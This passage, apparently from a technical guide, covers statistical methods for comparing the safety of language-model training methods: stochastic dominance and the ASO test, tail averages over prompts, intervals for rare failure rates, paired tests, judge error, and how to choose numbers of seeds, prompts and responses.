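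Nitsure and colleagues calculate a separate violation ratio for second-order dominance from running totals. Adding runs from worst to best, B's total is 10 points worse than A's after the first run, equal after the second, then 8, 15 and 21 points better. The squares of these differences are 100, 0, 64, 225 and 441, so the ratio for B over A is 100/830, or 0.12. Their definition integrates over every quantile instead of using these five totals, but gives the same value to two decimal places.

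The second-order ratio is lower than the first-order ratio of 0.29 because B's better runs offset its bad one as the totals grow. B's worst run is still 10 points less safe than A's, so a low second-order ratio does not mean that B is nearly as good as A in the worst case.

### The Almost Stochastic Order test

A violation ratio from five runs is only an estimate. The *Almost Stochastic Order* test, or ASO, asks whether the true ratio is below a chosen threshold. Dror and colleagues adapted it from del Barrio's work to compare neural networks, and Ulmer and colleagues included it in their software package. For a claim about two training methods on a fixed benchmark, researchers would carry it out as follows:

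1. Calculate the violation ratio from the checkpoints' scores.
2. Redraw each method's checkpoints with replacement and recalculate the ratio, repeating this many times.
3. Multiply the standard deviation of the redrawn ratios by 1.645 and add the result to the observed ratio.
4. Conclude that the method is better if the total is below the threshold.

The total in step 3 is a 95% upper confidence bound. The published formula contains extra factors for the numbers of runs, but they cancel out. With $\varepsilon^*$ for the redrawn ratios, it reduces to

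$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \varepsilon + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SD}(\varepsilon^*)$$

The original threshold was 0.5 or lower. At 0.5, the test checks whether B is closer to dominating A than A is to dominating B. Before accounting for uncertainty, the observed ratio of 0.29 would pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.2. The standard deviation of the redrawn ratios is about 0.28, so the upper bound is about 0.75 and B fails at both thresholds.

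The bound is unreliable with so few runs. In a third of the redraws, B's 44% run is missing and the ratio is zero. In about a quarter, that run appears two or more times and the ratio usually exceeds 0.5. The multiplier of 1.645 comes from a normal distribution, which describes this mixture poorly.

Dror and colleagues claim that ASO meets all their criteria for comparing neural networks and that earlier methods do not. The simulations by Ulmer and colleagues give a less favourable picture. To measure false positives, they drew both sets of scores from the same normal distribution. To measure missed differences, they drew them from normal distributions whose means differed by a third of a standard deviation. The table compares ASO at a threshold of 0.2 with an ordinary t-test at a p-value of 0.05:

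| Runs per method | ASO: false positives | t-test: false positives | ASO: missed differences | t-test: missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 84.8% | 73.2% |

With five runs per method, the tests perform about equally. As the number of runs increases, ASO produces fewer false positives but hardly gets better at finding a real difference of this size. Adding 15 training runs per method would reduce the chance of missing the difference by 15 percentage points with the t-test and by about 2 with ASO.

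Raising ASO's threshold to 0.5 makes it more sensitive, but its false-positive rate was then between 17% and 22%. It still missed 65% of differences with five runs and 44% with 20. The 95% bound doesn't keep false positives at 5% because two identical distributions have no gaps between their quantiles, so their true violation ratio is zero divided by zero. The thresholds therefore have to come from simulation. Ulmer and colleagues chose 0.2 because it gave an acceptable balance between false positives and missed differences, with a false-positive rate close to that of a conventional test.

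Ulmer and colleagues recommend ASO when the scores have an unusual or unknown distribution, and an appropriate conventional test when the distribution is known. Their results offer only limited support for using ASO in the first case. When the scores came from a mixture of two normal distributions and there were 20 runs per method, ASO missed 85% of differences and the t-test missed 65%, although neither produced false positives in more than 1% of simulations. Ulmer and colleagues consider false positives the more serious error in research. In a safety comparison, which error is more serious depends on which method is already in use, because missing a real improvement could leave the less safe method in place.

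### Ranking several models on several metrics

Choosing a threshold is harder with many models, because no single value is certain to give a consistent ranking. Nitsure and colleagues avoid the choice by calculating each model's violation ratio against every other model and averaging the results. The model with the lowest average ranks first. They call this *relative* dominance, and it has first-order and second-order versions. With only two models, it is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

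To combine several metrics, they replace each score with its percentile among the scores of all the models, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. This gives each response a single number even if the metrics have different scales. They call the result a metrics portfolio, after the financial methods that inspired it.

They tested the approach on toxicity, using five models with about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. Each model completed every prompt ten times, and an automatic classifier scored the completions on six measures, including insults and threats. When the classifier scored the completions alone, the ranking from least to most toxic was MPT-30B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. When it scored the prompts and completions together, Falcon 40B moved from fourth to second.

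First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the combined prompts, so the choice between them mattered less than the classifier's input. The type of prompt also mattered. MPT-30B did best on toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B did best on harmless ones, a difference that an overall ranking can hide.

The strongest evidence for paying attention to tails comes from a second test, with 12 models, 5,000 instructions and eight metrics. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by every method except *mean win rate*, which placed it sixth. Mean win rate measures how often a model beats the others, but not how badly it loses. The probability of superiority shares this weakness, so the result is a reason for caution about both. It isn't evidence against comparing average scores, since those do reflect the size of each loss.

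Nitsure and colleagues also found that second-order rankings agreed with ChatGPT's assessments much better than mean win rates did. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking.

With relative dominance, adding a third model could also reverse the order of two methods whose responses haven't changed. The third model changes the pool that determines the percentiles and adds another ratio to each average, and either change could cause the reversal. A laboratory comparing methods A and B should therefore calculate the ratio for that pair directly.

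Combining the metrics into one number also loses information about how they relate to each other. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) defines a violation ratio for several metrics jointly. This ratio also runs from 0 to 1, and it becomes the ordinary violation ratio when there is a single metric and a suitable penalty.

### Tail averages over prompts

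The tail of a distribution over prompts is the set of requests that a model handles worst. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues combined these ratings into one risk score with no practical upper limit, then averaged each model's scores over the worst 5% of its prompts, or about 45 prompts.

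The tail average sometimes ranks models differently from the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). This was the only pair among the 11 models whose order changed.

Abhishek and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but their published scores don't support it. In every pair of models whose tail averages differ by a factor of two, the means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. On this benchmark, the mean scores alone predict the ranking of the tails almost perfectly.

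They estimated uncertainty by resampling the prompts, and could distinguish 80% of the model pairs by their tail averages. They therefore suggest sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them individually. This is sensible, but they tested only one checkpoint of each model and took one response to each prompt, so the intervals leave out variation between checkpoints and between repeated responses.

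Using one response per prompt also biases the tail average upwards. Suppose a checkpoint has a 10% chance of an unsafe response on every prompt, and a judge labels one response to each. About 90 of 901 responses will be unsafe, so the worst 5% of prompts will all have a measured rate of 100%, even though all prompts are equally risky. Graded scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. Researchers can avoid it by collecting several responses per prompt, using some to identify the worst prompts and the rest to measure the rate on those prompts.

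The judges are another reason for caution, because two of the three were also among the tested models, and one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best score. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe the results as conditional on their choice of judges.

### Distributions over seeds, prompts and responses

The published examples apply dominance to different things. Dror and colleagues compare training runs, Abhishek and colleagues compare prompts, and Nitsure and colleagues compare individual responses to many prompts. A bad tail has a different meaning in each case:

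| Distribution over | Each value is | A bad tail means that |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | One checkpoint's average rate | Some runs produce unusually unsafe models |
| Prompts | The rate on one prompt | The model is vulnerable to certain requests |
| Responses | The severity of one response | Some responses are much more harmful than others |

A method could do well on one distribution and badly on another. For example, its checkpoints might all fail completely on the same quarter of the prompts, so their failure rates would all be near 25% and the distribution over training runs would be narrow.

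When the judge labels each response only safe or unsafe, the distribution of scores across responses contains no more information than their average. Every score is 0 or 1, so the method with the lower unsafe-response rate has first-order dominance. Comparing these distributions is useful only when the judge grades severity.

The distribution of unsafe-response rates across prompts can improve even when the rates on some prompts get much worse. Suppose method A's rates on three prompts are 10%, 50% and 90%, and method B's rates on the same prompts are 80%, 40% and 5%. Sorted from lowest to highest, B's rates are 5%, 40% and 80%, which are lower than A's at every rank. B therefore has first-order dominance over A, even though its rate on the first prompt is 70 percentage points higher.

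Sorting the rates discards which prompt each one belongs to. This matters for language models because retraining can change which prompts fail, as the experiment with 150 models showed. Researchers who compare methods on the same prompts should therefore also examine the difference for each prompt, including the largest increases. They need enough responses per prompt to tell a real increase from noise, and should confirm the largest increases with new responses.

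Evaluation noise also affects distributions over training runs, and a smaller evaluation makes two methods' runs overlap more even when the methods haven't changed. In the first invented example, the methods' true means differ by 6 points and the training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the seed effects are normally distributed, the true probability of superiority for method B is 0.92. Testing each checkpoint with 400 prompts and five responses per prompt adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 point, which lowers the expected estimate only to 0.91. With 100 prompts and one response to each, the noise rises to about 3.5 points and the expected estimate falls to 0.82.

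Noise can also hide a difference in consistency. If one method's training runs have a true standard deviation of 1 point and another's have 3, the same 3.5 points of noise would make the observed standard deviations about 3.6 and 4.6, so the first method would look nearly as erratic as the second. Because of this noise, a laboratory that finds one checkpoint with a very bad score should evaluate it again before concluding that the training method is unstable.

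ASO redraws only the checkpoint scores, so it holds the prompts fixed, as other tests on those scores do. In the second data set, if new prompts raised all five of B's rates by 2 points relative to A's, the violation ratio would increase from 0.29 to 0.51. A shift of that size is quite possible, because in the first example the choice of templates alone gave the difference a standard error of 1.7 points. To support a claim about new prompts, researchers can recalculate the ratio in each redraw of the Multi-Bootstrap.

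### When dominance is worth reporting

The mean is the right basis for a decision if harm is proportional to the number of unsafe responses. If a company deployed all five checkpoints from each method and each checkpoint received the same number of harmful requests, method B's checkpoints would give 25.8 unsafe responses per 100 requests and method A's would give 30. How those responses were distributed among the checkpoints would not affect the total.

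The distribution matters if a very unsafe model does disproportionate harm, for instance by attracting people looking for a model that will help them. One way to account for this is to give worse runs more weight when averaging. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the mean and the tail average are both weighted averages of the same quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, while the tail average gives weight only to the worst ones. With weights of 1 to 5 from the safest run to the least safe, method A scores 31.3 and method B scores 29.1, so B still does better. A second-order result for one method means that the other can't do better under any weights that rise or stay level towards the worst run.

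How much a bad run matters also depends on whether the laboratory would notice it. A laboratory that tests every checkpoint before release will notice a rate of 44% and can train another model. If each run with method B were equally likely to give any of the five results, a laboratory that trained two models and kept the safer one would end up with a rate of 44% only 4% of the time. Bad runs are a greater problem when training is too expensive to repeat, or when the evaluation leaves out the requests the model fails on.

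No measure can account for bad runs that haven't occurred. Arza and colleagues give an artificial example in which the method with the slightly lower mean error produces an error more than three times its usual size in one run out of 40. A set of five training runs would include no such error 88% of the time. That method would then look consistently better, and its violation ratio might well be zero.

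Dominance measures also give little information about whether a difference is large enough to matter. If every gap in the second data set were a tenth as large, the violation ratio would still be 0.29 and the probability of superiority 0.80, but the means would differ by only 0.42 points. A method whose runs are all better by a trivial amount can have a perfect score on both measures.

For most safety comparisons, the mean difference and its confidence interval should therefore be the main result. The mean has a known standard error that can account for variation across training runs, prompts and responses, and it is in units that readers can weigh against cost or helpfulness. With five training runs per method, researchers can list every checkpoint's score beside the mean, which shows a bad run more clearly than any index. The probability of superiority is a useful addition when readers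 want to know how often one method would be safer than the other. A tail average is useful when the worst prompts or runs matter most, provided that researchers choose the cutoff before seeing the results, because the cutoff can change which method looks safer. In the invented data, the worst single run favours method A, the worst two give a tie and the worst three favour method B.

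## Small samples and failure rates near zero

A safe model may fail on only a handful of test prompts, or on none. The usual 95% interval for an observed failure rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent prompts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a checkpoint gives no unsafe responses to 300 prompts, $\hat p$ and its standard error are both zero, so the confidence interval computed from them runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this would mean we are certain that the model never fails. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every sample redrawn from 300 safe labels contains only safe labels.

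It is better to ask which true failure rates could plausibly have produced a clean result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 prompts, that chance is 4.9%. Higher rates would produce a clean result even less often, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. In general, the bound is approximately $3/n$. This is known as the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

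Whether such a bound is useful depends on how rare the harm is. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures puts the rate below 0.57%. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get this result 59% of the time. The result would barely help to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%. It is only 0.07 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so it would be strong evidence for 0.5% over 1%.

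### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

Three common replacements for the normal interval give sensible results near zero.

The *Wilson interval* contains every rate $p$ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The *exact* or *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate but usually makes the interval wider.

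A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior distribution for the rate. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, $k$ failures in $n$ prompts give a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. The prior has the same effect as adding one failure and one safe response to the data, which matters little with 300 prompts but a good deal with 20.

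| Interval | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 7 of 300 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0% | −0.25 to 1.59% | 0.63 to 4.04% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0 to 1.26% | 0.18 to 2.40% | 1.13 to 4.74% | 97% |
| Exact | 0 to 1.22% | 0.08 to 2.39% | 0.94 to 4.75% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01 to 1.22% | 0.21 to 2.38% | 1.15 to 4.73% | 97% |

With zero failures, the upper limits are above 1% because these intervals are two-sided and allow only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The three replacement intervals differ far less from each other than from the normal interval.

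### Simulations of small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow and exact intervals were wider than necessary, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage.

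The 92.5% figure understates the problem for safety tests, because few of the simulated rates were close to zero. The simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because its prior was the same uniform distribution that generated the rates. A Bayesian interval has the correct average coverage whenever its prior matches the distribution of the true values. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

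Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides a harder test. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. Its simulations use 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with at most 100 items, and report the worst case as well as the average:

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
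| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Bayesian | 94.9% | 81.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Coverage near 17% is about what we would expect with ten items and a 2% failure rate, since 82% of such samples contain no failures. On small samples drawn from real benchmark results, the normal interval covered the full benchmark's score 90.6% of the time, and the Wilson interval covered it 95.8% of the time.

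The Wilson interval is a good general choice. Arawjo recommends it, and evalstats uses it by default for yes-or-no scores. For a claim that a failure rate is below some limit, the exact interval may be better, because its coverage never falls below 95% and it was only about 10% wider than Wilson on average.

### Comparing two rare rates

Suppose two checkpoints each answer their own 300 prompts, and one fails twice and the other seven times. The second rate is 3.5 times the first. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the checkpoints were equally safe. Each of the nine failures would then be about equally likely to come from either checkpoint, as in nine coin tosses, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.18. The normal approximation gives 0.09.

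The data are compatible with a wide range of ratios. An exact 95% interval based on the nine failures runs from about 0.7 to 35 for the ratio of the second rate to the first. For the difference, an interval combining the two Wilson intervals runs from −0.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

Fisher's test is cautious, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw many values from each checkpoint's Beta distribution and compare them. Here the second checkpoint has the higher rate in about 95% of draws, which leaves about a 5% chance that the first is less safe. Fisher's p-value is larger, at 0.18, because it covers both directions and includes the full probability of the observed split. The *mid-p* version includes only half of that probability and gives 0.11. Halving 0.11 for one direction gives a value close to the Bayesian 5%.

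If neither checkpoint had failed, each one's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the results wouldn't show that the checkpoints are equally safe.

### When both checkpoints answer the same prompts

When two checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, researchers can compare them with *McNemar's test*, which uses only the prompts where one checkpoint fails and the other does not. If the checkpoints are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that fails on any of these prompts. This is the sign-flip test from earlier, applied to yes-or-no scores.

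The totals of two and seven failures are therefore not enough to calculate the p-value, which depends on how many failures the checkpoints have in common:

| Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Adding 10,000 prompts that both checkpoints refuse would not change these p-values, but would greatly shrink the difference between their failure rates. The p-values are evidence about which checkpoint is safer, but they don't measure how much safer it is.

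Arawjo recommends computing the confidence interval with the Bonett–Price method, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and two to the number of prompts, then applies a formula based on the normal distribution. Its lowest coverage in the simulations was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for shared questions. It gave fewer false positives (1.2% compared with 2.3%) but was less likely to detect real differences (20% compared with 24%).

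Arawjo pairs this interval with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, partly because the two usually agree on whether a result is significant. They can still disagree in borderline cases, such as the last row of the table, where the mid-p value is 0.03 but the Bonett–Price interval (−0.05 to 3.4 points) includes zero.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Qiu found that intervals based on this assumption can be far too narrow when prompts share a source. A single template could easily account for all five disagreements in that row.

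### Judge errors among rare failures

When failures are rare, a judge with a small error rate can flag more safe responses than real failures. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a checkpoint that never fails will appear to fail about three times in 300. The judge can also miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them and flags none of 300 responses, the true failure rate is below about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

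The evalstats package can correct for judge error with *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random sample of the responses, and the package uses their disagreements with the judge to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or method, which is too few when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 1%, a random sample of 30 responses contains no failures 74% of the time. The judge may then agree with people on all 30, in which case the package treats the judge as perfect, a weakness Arawjo acknowledges.

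It is more efficient for people to check every response the judge flags, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the unflagged responses. If they sample 300 and all are safe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, with 95% confidence, on the share of failures among the unflagged responses.

### Four prompts out of 328

A published count of rare failures can also be ambiguous about what it counts. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic tested on 328 held-out prompts. On four of them, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%.

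But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know what share of the 1,640 was harmful, which the model card doesn't report. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. The card reports only that the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases.

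Dividing four by 1,640 would therefore mix a count of prompts with a count of responses. Researchers also cannot safely compare the share of failed prompts between tests that used different numbers of responses per prompt. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 5% of the time would produce at least one failure in 23% of tests with five responses and in 64% of tests with 20.

Some harmful responses are too rare to find this way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often they occur using importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. The results match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

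### When one training run has most of the failures

All the intervals and tests so far in this section concern existing checkpoints. Claims about training methods also have to allow for runs with different failure rates, and rare failures can be very unevenly distributed. In a third invented data set, a laboratory trains five checkpoints with each of two methods and tests each on 300 prompts:

| Method | Failures in each run | Total | Rate |
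|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 35 of 1,500 | 2.3% |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 14 | 15 of 1,500 | 1.0% |

Fisher's test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.006 in favour of method B. A permutation test that exchanges whole checkpoints gives 0.25. Fisher's test makes the evidence look strong because it assumes that B's 15 failures are independent, when 14 of them came from one training run. If all five runs had the same failure rate and failures were independent, the chance of any run having at least 14 of the 15 would be about one in 100 million.

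A *beta-binomial model* lets the rate vary between runs. Each run $s$ has its own rate $q_s$, drawn from a Beta distribution, and its number of failures $X_s$ follows a binomial distribution with that rate:

$$q_s \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad X_s \mid q_s \sim \text{Binomial}(n, q_s)$$

The average rate is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The correlation between two responses from the same run is $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, so with training runs as the clusters, the design effect is $1 + (n-1)\rho$. The variance of Method B's observed rates is 12.8 times what a constant rate of 1% would produce, so $\rho$ is about 0.04. Even this small correlation makes the 1,500 responses equivalent to about 117 independent ones.

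These values correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.24 and a $\beta$ of about 24. With these parameters, the beta-binomial model predicts that about half of all runs would have no failures on 300 prompts and that about 7% would have a true failure rate above 4%. If every run had a true rate of 1%, only 5% of runs would have no failures. Method B had no failures in three of its five runs, so the beta-binomial model describes its results much better than a constant rate does.

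The model also estimates each checkpoint's failure rate by combining that checkpoint's result with the pattern across runs. The estimate is about 0.08% for a checkpoint with no failures and 4.4% for the one with 14. A laboratory could use these estimates to choose a checkpoint to release, although they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of rates.

The assumed shape of the distribution of failure rates across runs is hard to check with so few runs. The logistic mixed model described earlier is an alternative that is also a *hierarchical model*, with one level for runs and another for responses, but it assumes a different shape. If training usually succeeds but occasionally goes wrong in a particular way, the rates might instead fall into two separate groups.

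Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model for questions grouped by task. The same model could be used for questions grouped by training run, but the prior would need to change. Under their prior, $\alpha+\beta$ averages 1, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 within groups, and values as large as the 24 estimated for method B are practically impossible. For a method with a low average failure rate, using this prior amounts to assuming that most runs almost never fail and a few almost always do. Researchers should choose a prior that allows much smaller differences between runs, and repeat the analysis with other priors, because five runs may not be enough to outweigh a poor choice.

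More prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. If all five of method B's checkpoints had had no failures in 1,500 total responses, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate. But suppose a quarter of the method's training runs produce a model that fails 5% of the time and the rest produce models that never fail. The average failure rate would be 1.25%, about six times that bound, yet a laboratory that trained five models would see no bad runs 24% of the time. Finding no bad runs out of five is compatible with a true share of bad runs as high as 45%.

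## Choosing the number of seeds, prompts and responses, and reporting the result

The invented laboratory's interval for method B's advantage runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the improvement could be trivial or large. The laboratory could have predicted roughly that width before training anything, because it depends mainly on the variance components and the number of seeds, templates, prompts and responses.

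### Power and the minimum detectable difference

*Power* is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when the true difference has a stated size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

An estimate is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall short of that line. For 80% of them to pass it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

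$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

The multiplier for 90% power is 3.24. With a standard error of 2.65 points, the laboratory's design has a minimum detectable difference of 7.4 points at 80% power. If the true difference is 6 points, the design has about a 60% chance of detecting it.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true difference were 4 points, about a third of experiments with this design would give a significant result. The average estimate in that third would be about 7 points, because only overestimates are large enough to be significant.

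The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the standard error is known accurately. The multiplier rises to about 2.9 with the laboratory's 23 degrees of freedom, and to about 3.8 for a fixed benchmark with three seeds per method.

Miller turns the same relation into a sample size for comparing two finished models. If $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the response variances, and each model answers every question $K$ times, the number of independent questions needed is

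$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values are usually 1.96, for a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions if there is no response noise and $\omega^2 = 1/9$. His pairing formula gives $\omega^2 = 1/12$ instead, which would lower the number of questions to about 730.

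His formula has no term for training seeds, so it can't plan a comparison of training methods. Adding the seed and interaction terms from the four-term variance formula, with $D$ for the design effect of the templates, gives the number of prompts as

$$n_p = \frac{D\sigma^2_\Delta + (\sigma^2_{SP,A} + \sigma^2_{SP,B})/n_s + (\sigma^2_{e,A} + \sigma^2_{e,B})/(n_s n_r)}{\delta^2/(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 - (\sigma^2_{S,A} + \sigma^2_{S,B})/n_s}$$

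If the seed term in the denominator is larger than the term it is subtracted from, the denominator is negative and no number of prompts is enough. This would happen if the laboratory tried to detect 6 points with three seeds per method. It would need about 16,000 prompts with four seeds, 1,380 with five and 460 with ten.

### Which number to increase

The table applies the multiplier of 2.8 to variations on the laboratory's design, which has five seeds per method, 80 templates with five prompts each, and five responses per prompt:

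| Design | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 2.65 | 7.4 |
| Ten times the responses | 2.61 | 7.3 |
| Twice the prompts, same templates | 2.56 | 7.2 |
| Twice the templates | 2.30 | 6.4 |
| Twice the seeds | 2.24 | 6.3 |
| Twice the seeds and twice the templates | 1.84 | 5.2 |
| One seed per method | 4.80 | 13.4 |
| Five seeds, unlimited templates | 1.90 | 5.3 |
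| Unlimited seeds, 80 templates | 1.73 | 4.9 |

Collecting 90,000 more responses per method would barely help. Doubling both the seeds and the templates would help slightly more than writing unlimited templates for the same five seeds.

Extra responses help more when the training runs are fixed and each prompt has only one response. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two finished models on 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

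Even then, spreading the same number of responses over more prompts is usually better. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), a study of simulated consumer surveys, 20 variants of a prompt with five responses each gave more power for nearly every model than five variants with 20 responses each. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreements between repeats to narrow the confidence interval when a model's results are stable.

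Researchers have to measure run-to-run noise to know how much repeating runs can help. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) analyses 27 independent attempts by language models to improve the software that controls them. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the smallest average change the experiment could detect was 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats would lower that to 5.9 points if repeated runs of the same software have a standard deviation of 4 points, and to 2.1 points if they have a standard deviation of 8.

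When all runs cost the same and scores vary equally between runs of each method, both methods should have the same number of runs. With four runs split evenly, the standard error of the difference between the methods' mean scores equals the standard deviation between runs. Splitting them three to one, as in the *HARC* comparisons, makes the standard error 15% larger.

### What seeds and templates cost

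Prices change the best allocation. Suppose the laboratory has $10,000, that writing a template with its five requests costs $20, and that generating and judging one response costs one cent. With five responses per prompt, the best designs for three training prices are:

| Price of one training run | Seeds per method | Templates | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
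| $50 | 24 | 237 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| $500 | 6 | 173 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| $2,000 | 2 | 95 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

As a rough rule, the number of seeds or templates should be proportional to √(variance / cost), where variance is the amount contributed by one seed or template and cost is the cost of adding one. If training runs become four times as expensive, the ratio of seeds to templates should therefore fall by about half.

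The last row understates the minimum detectable difference, because two seeds per method give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between runs. With about three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is close to 4 and the minimum detectable difference is about 14 points.

In the first row, responses take up more than a quarter of the budget. Collecting one response per prompt instead of five would allow 33 seeds and 287 templates on the same budget, and lower the standard error to 1.2 points.

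Extra evaluations are worthwhile when they take almost no time. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment, detecting a 5-point difference took 43 pairs of training runs with one evaluation each, or 36 pairs with three. A pair took about 11 minutes to train, so the extra evaluations would save over an hour of training. Replaying all 21 saved stages and the final weights of a run three times took about a minute, and the final score needs only the final weights.

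Repeating pretraining takes far more compute. By Chang and colleagues' figures, one model's average non-refusal rate has an error of 3.44 points, so two single models would have to differ by 13.6 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reducing the error to 1 point requires averaging over 12 base models for each dataset. If 7-billion-parameter models varied as much, comparing two datasets this precisely would take 24 pretraining runs at about 15,000 GPU-hours each, or about 360,000 GPU-hours in total.

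The same figures give an error of about 2.4 points for two base models with one post-training seed each, and about 2.9 points for one base model with four post-training seeds.

### Estimating the variances beforehand

These calculations need variance components, which must come from a small pilot experiment or earlier results. In the November 2026 study of questions that share a source, Qiu tested how well such planning works. He estimated the variances from one set of data, predicted how much a score would vary if the questions came from fewer sources, and compared the prediction with results on data he had set aside.

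On GSM-Symbolic, the set of maths problems made from templates, he predicted that scores would vary 3.49 times as much with ten templates as with 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 random splits of the data.

Larger pilots gave more accurate predictions. With 15 to 24 source questions, 90% of the predictions were between 12% too low and 16% too high. With six, the same share were between 38% too low and 20% too high. Qiu therefore recommends taking several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

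In his worked example, a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems. The standard deviation would be 2.6 points with 100 templates of one problem each, 3.9 with 50 templates of two, and 6.4 with 20 templates of five. Of the designs he considers, only those with at least 50 templates meet the target. With only 20 templates, doubling the number of problems per template would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

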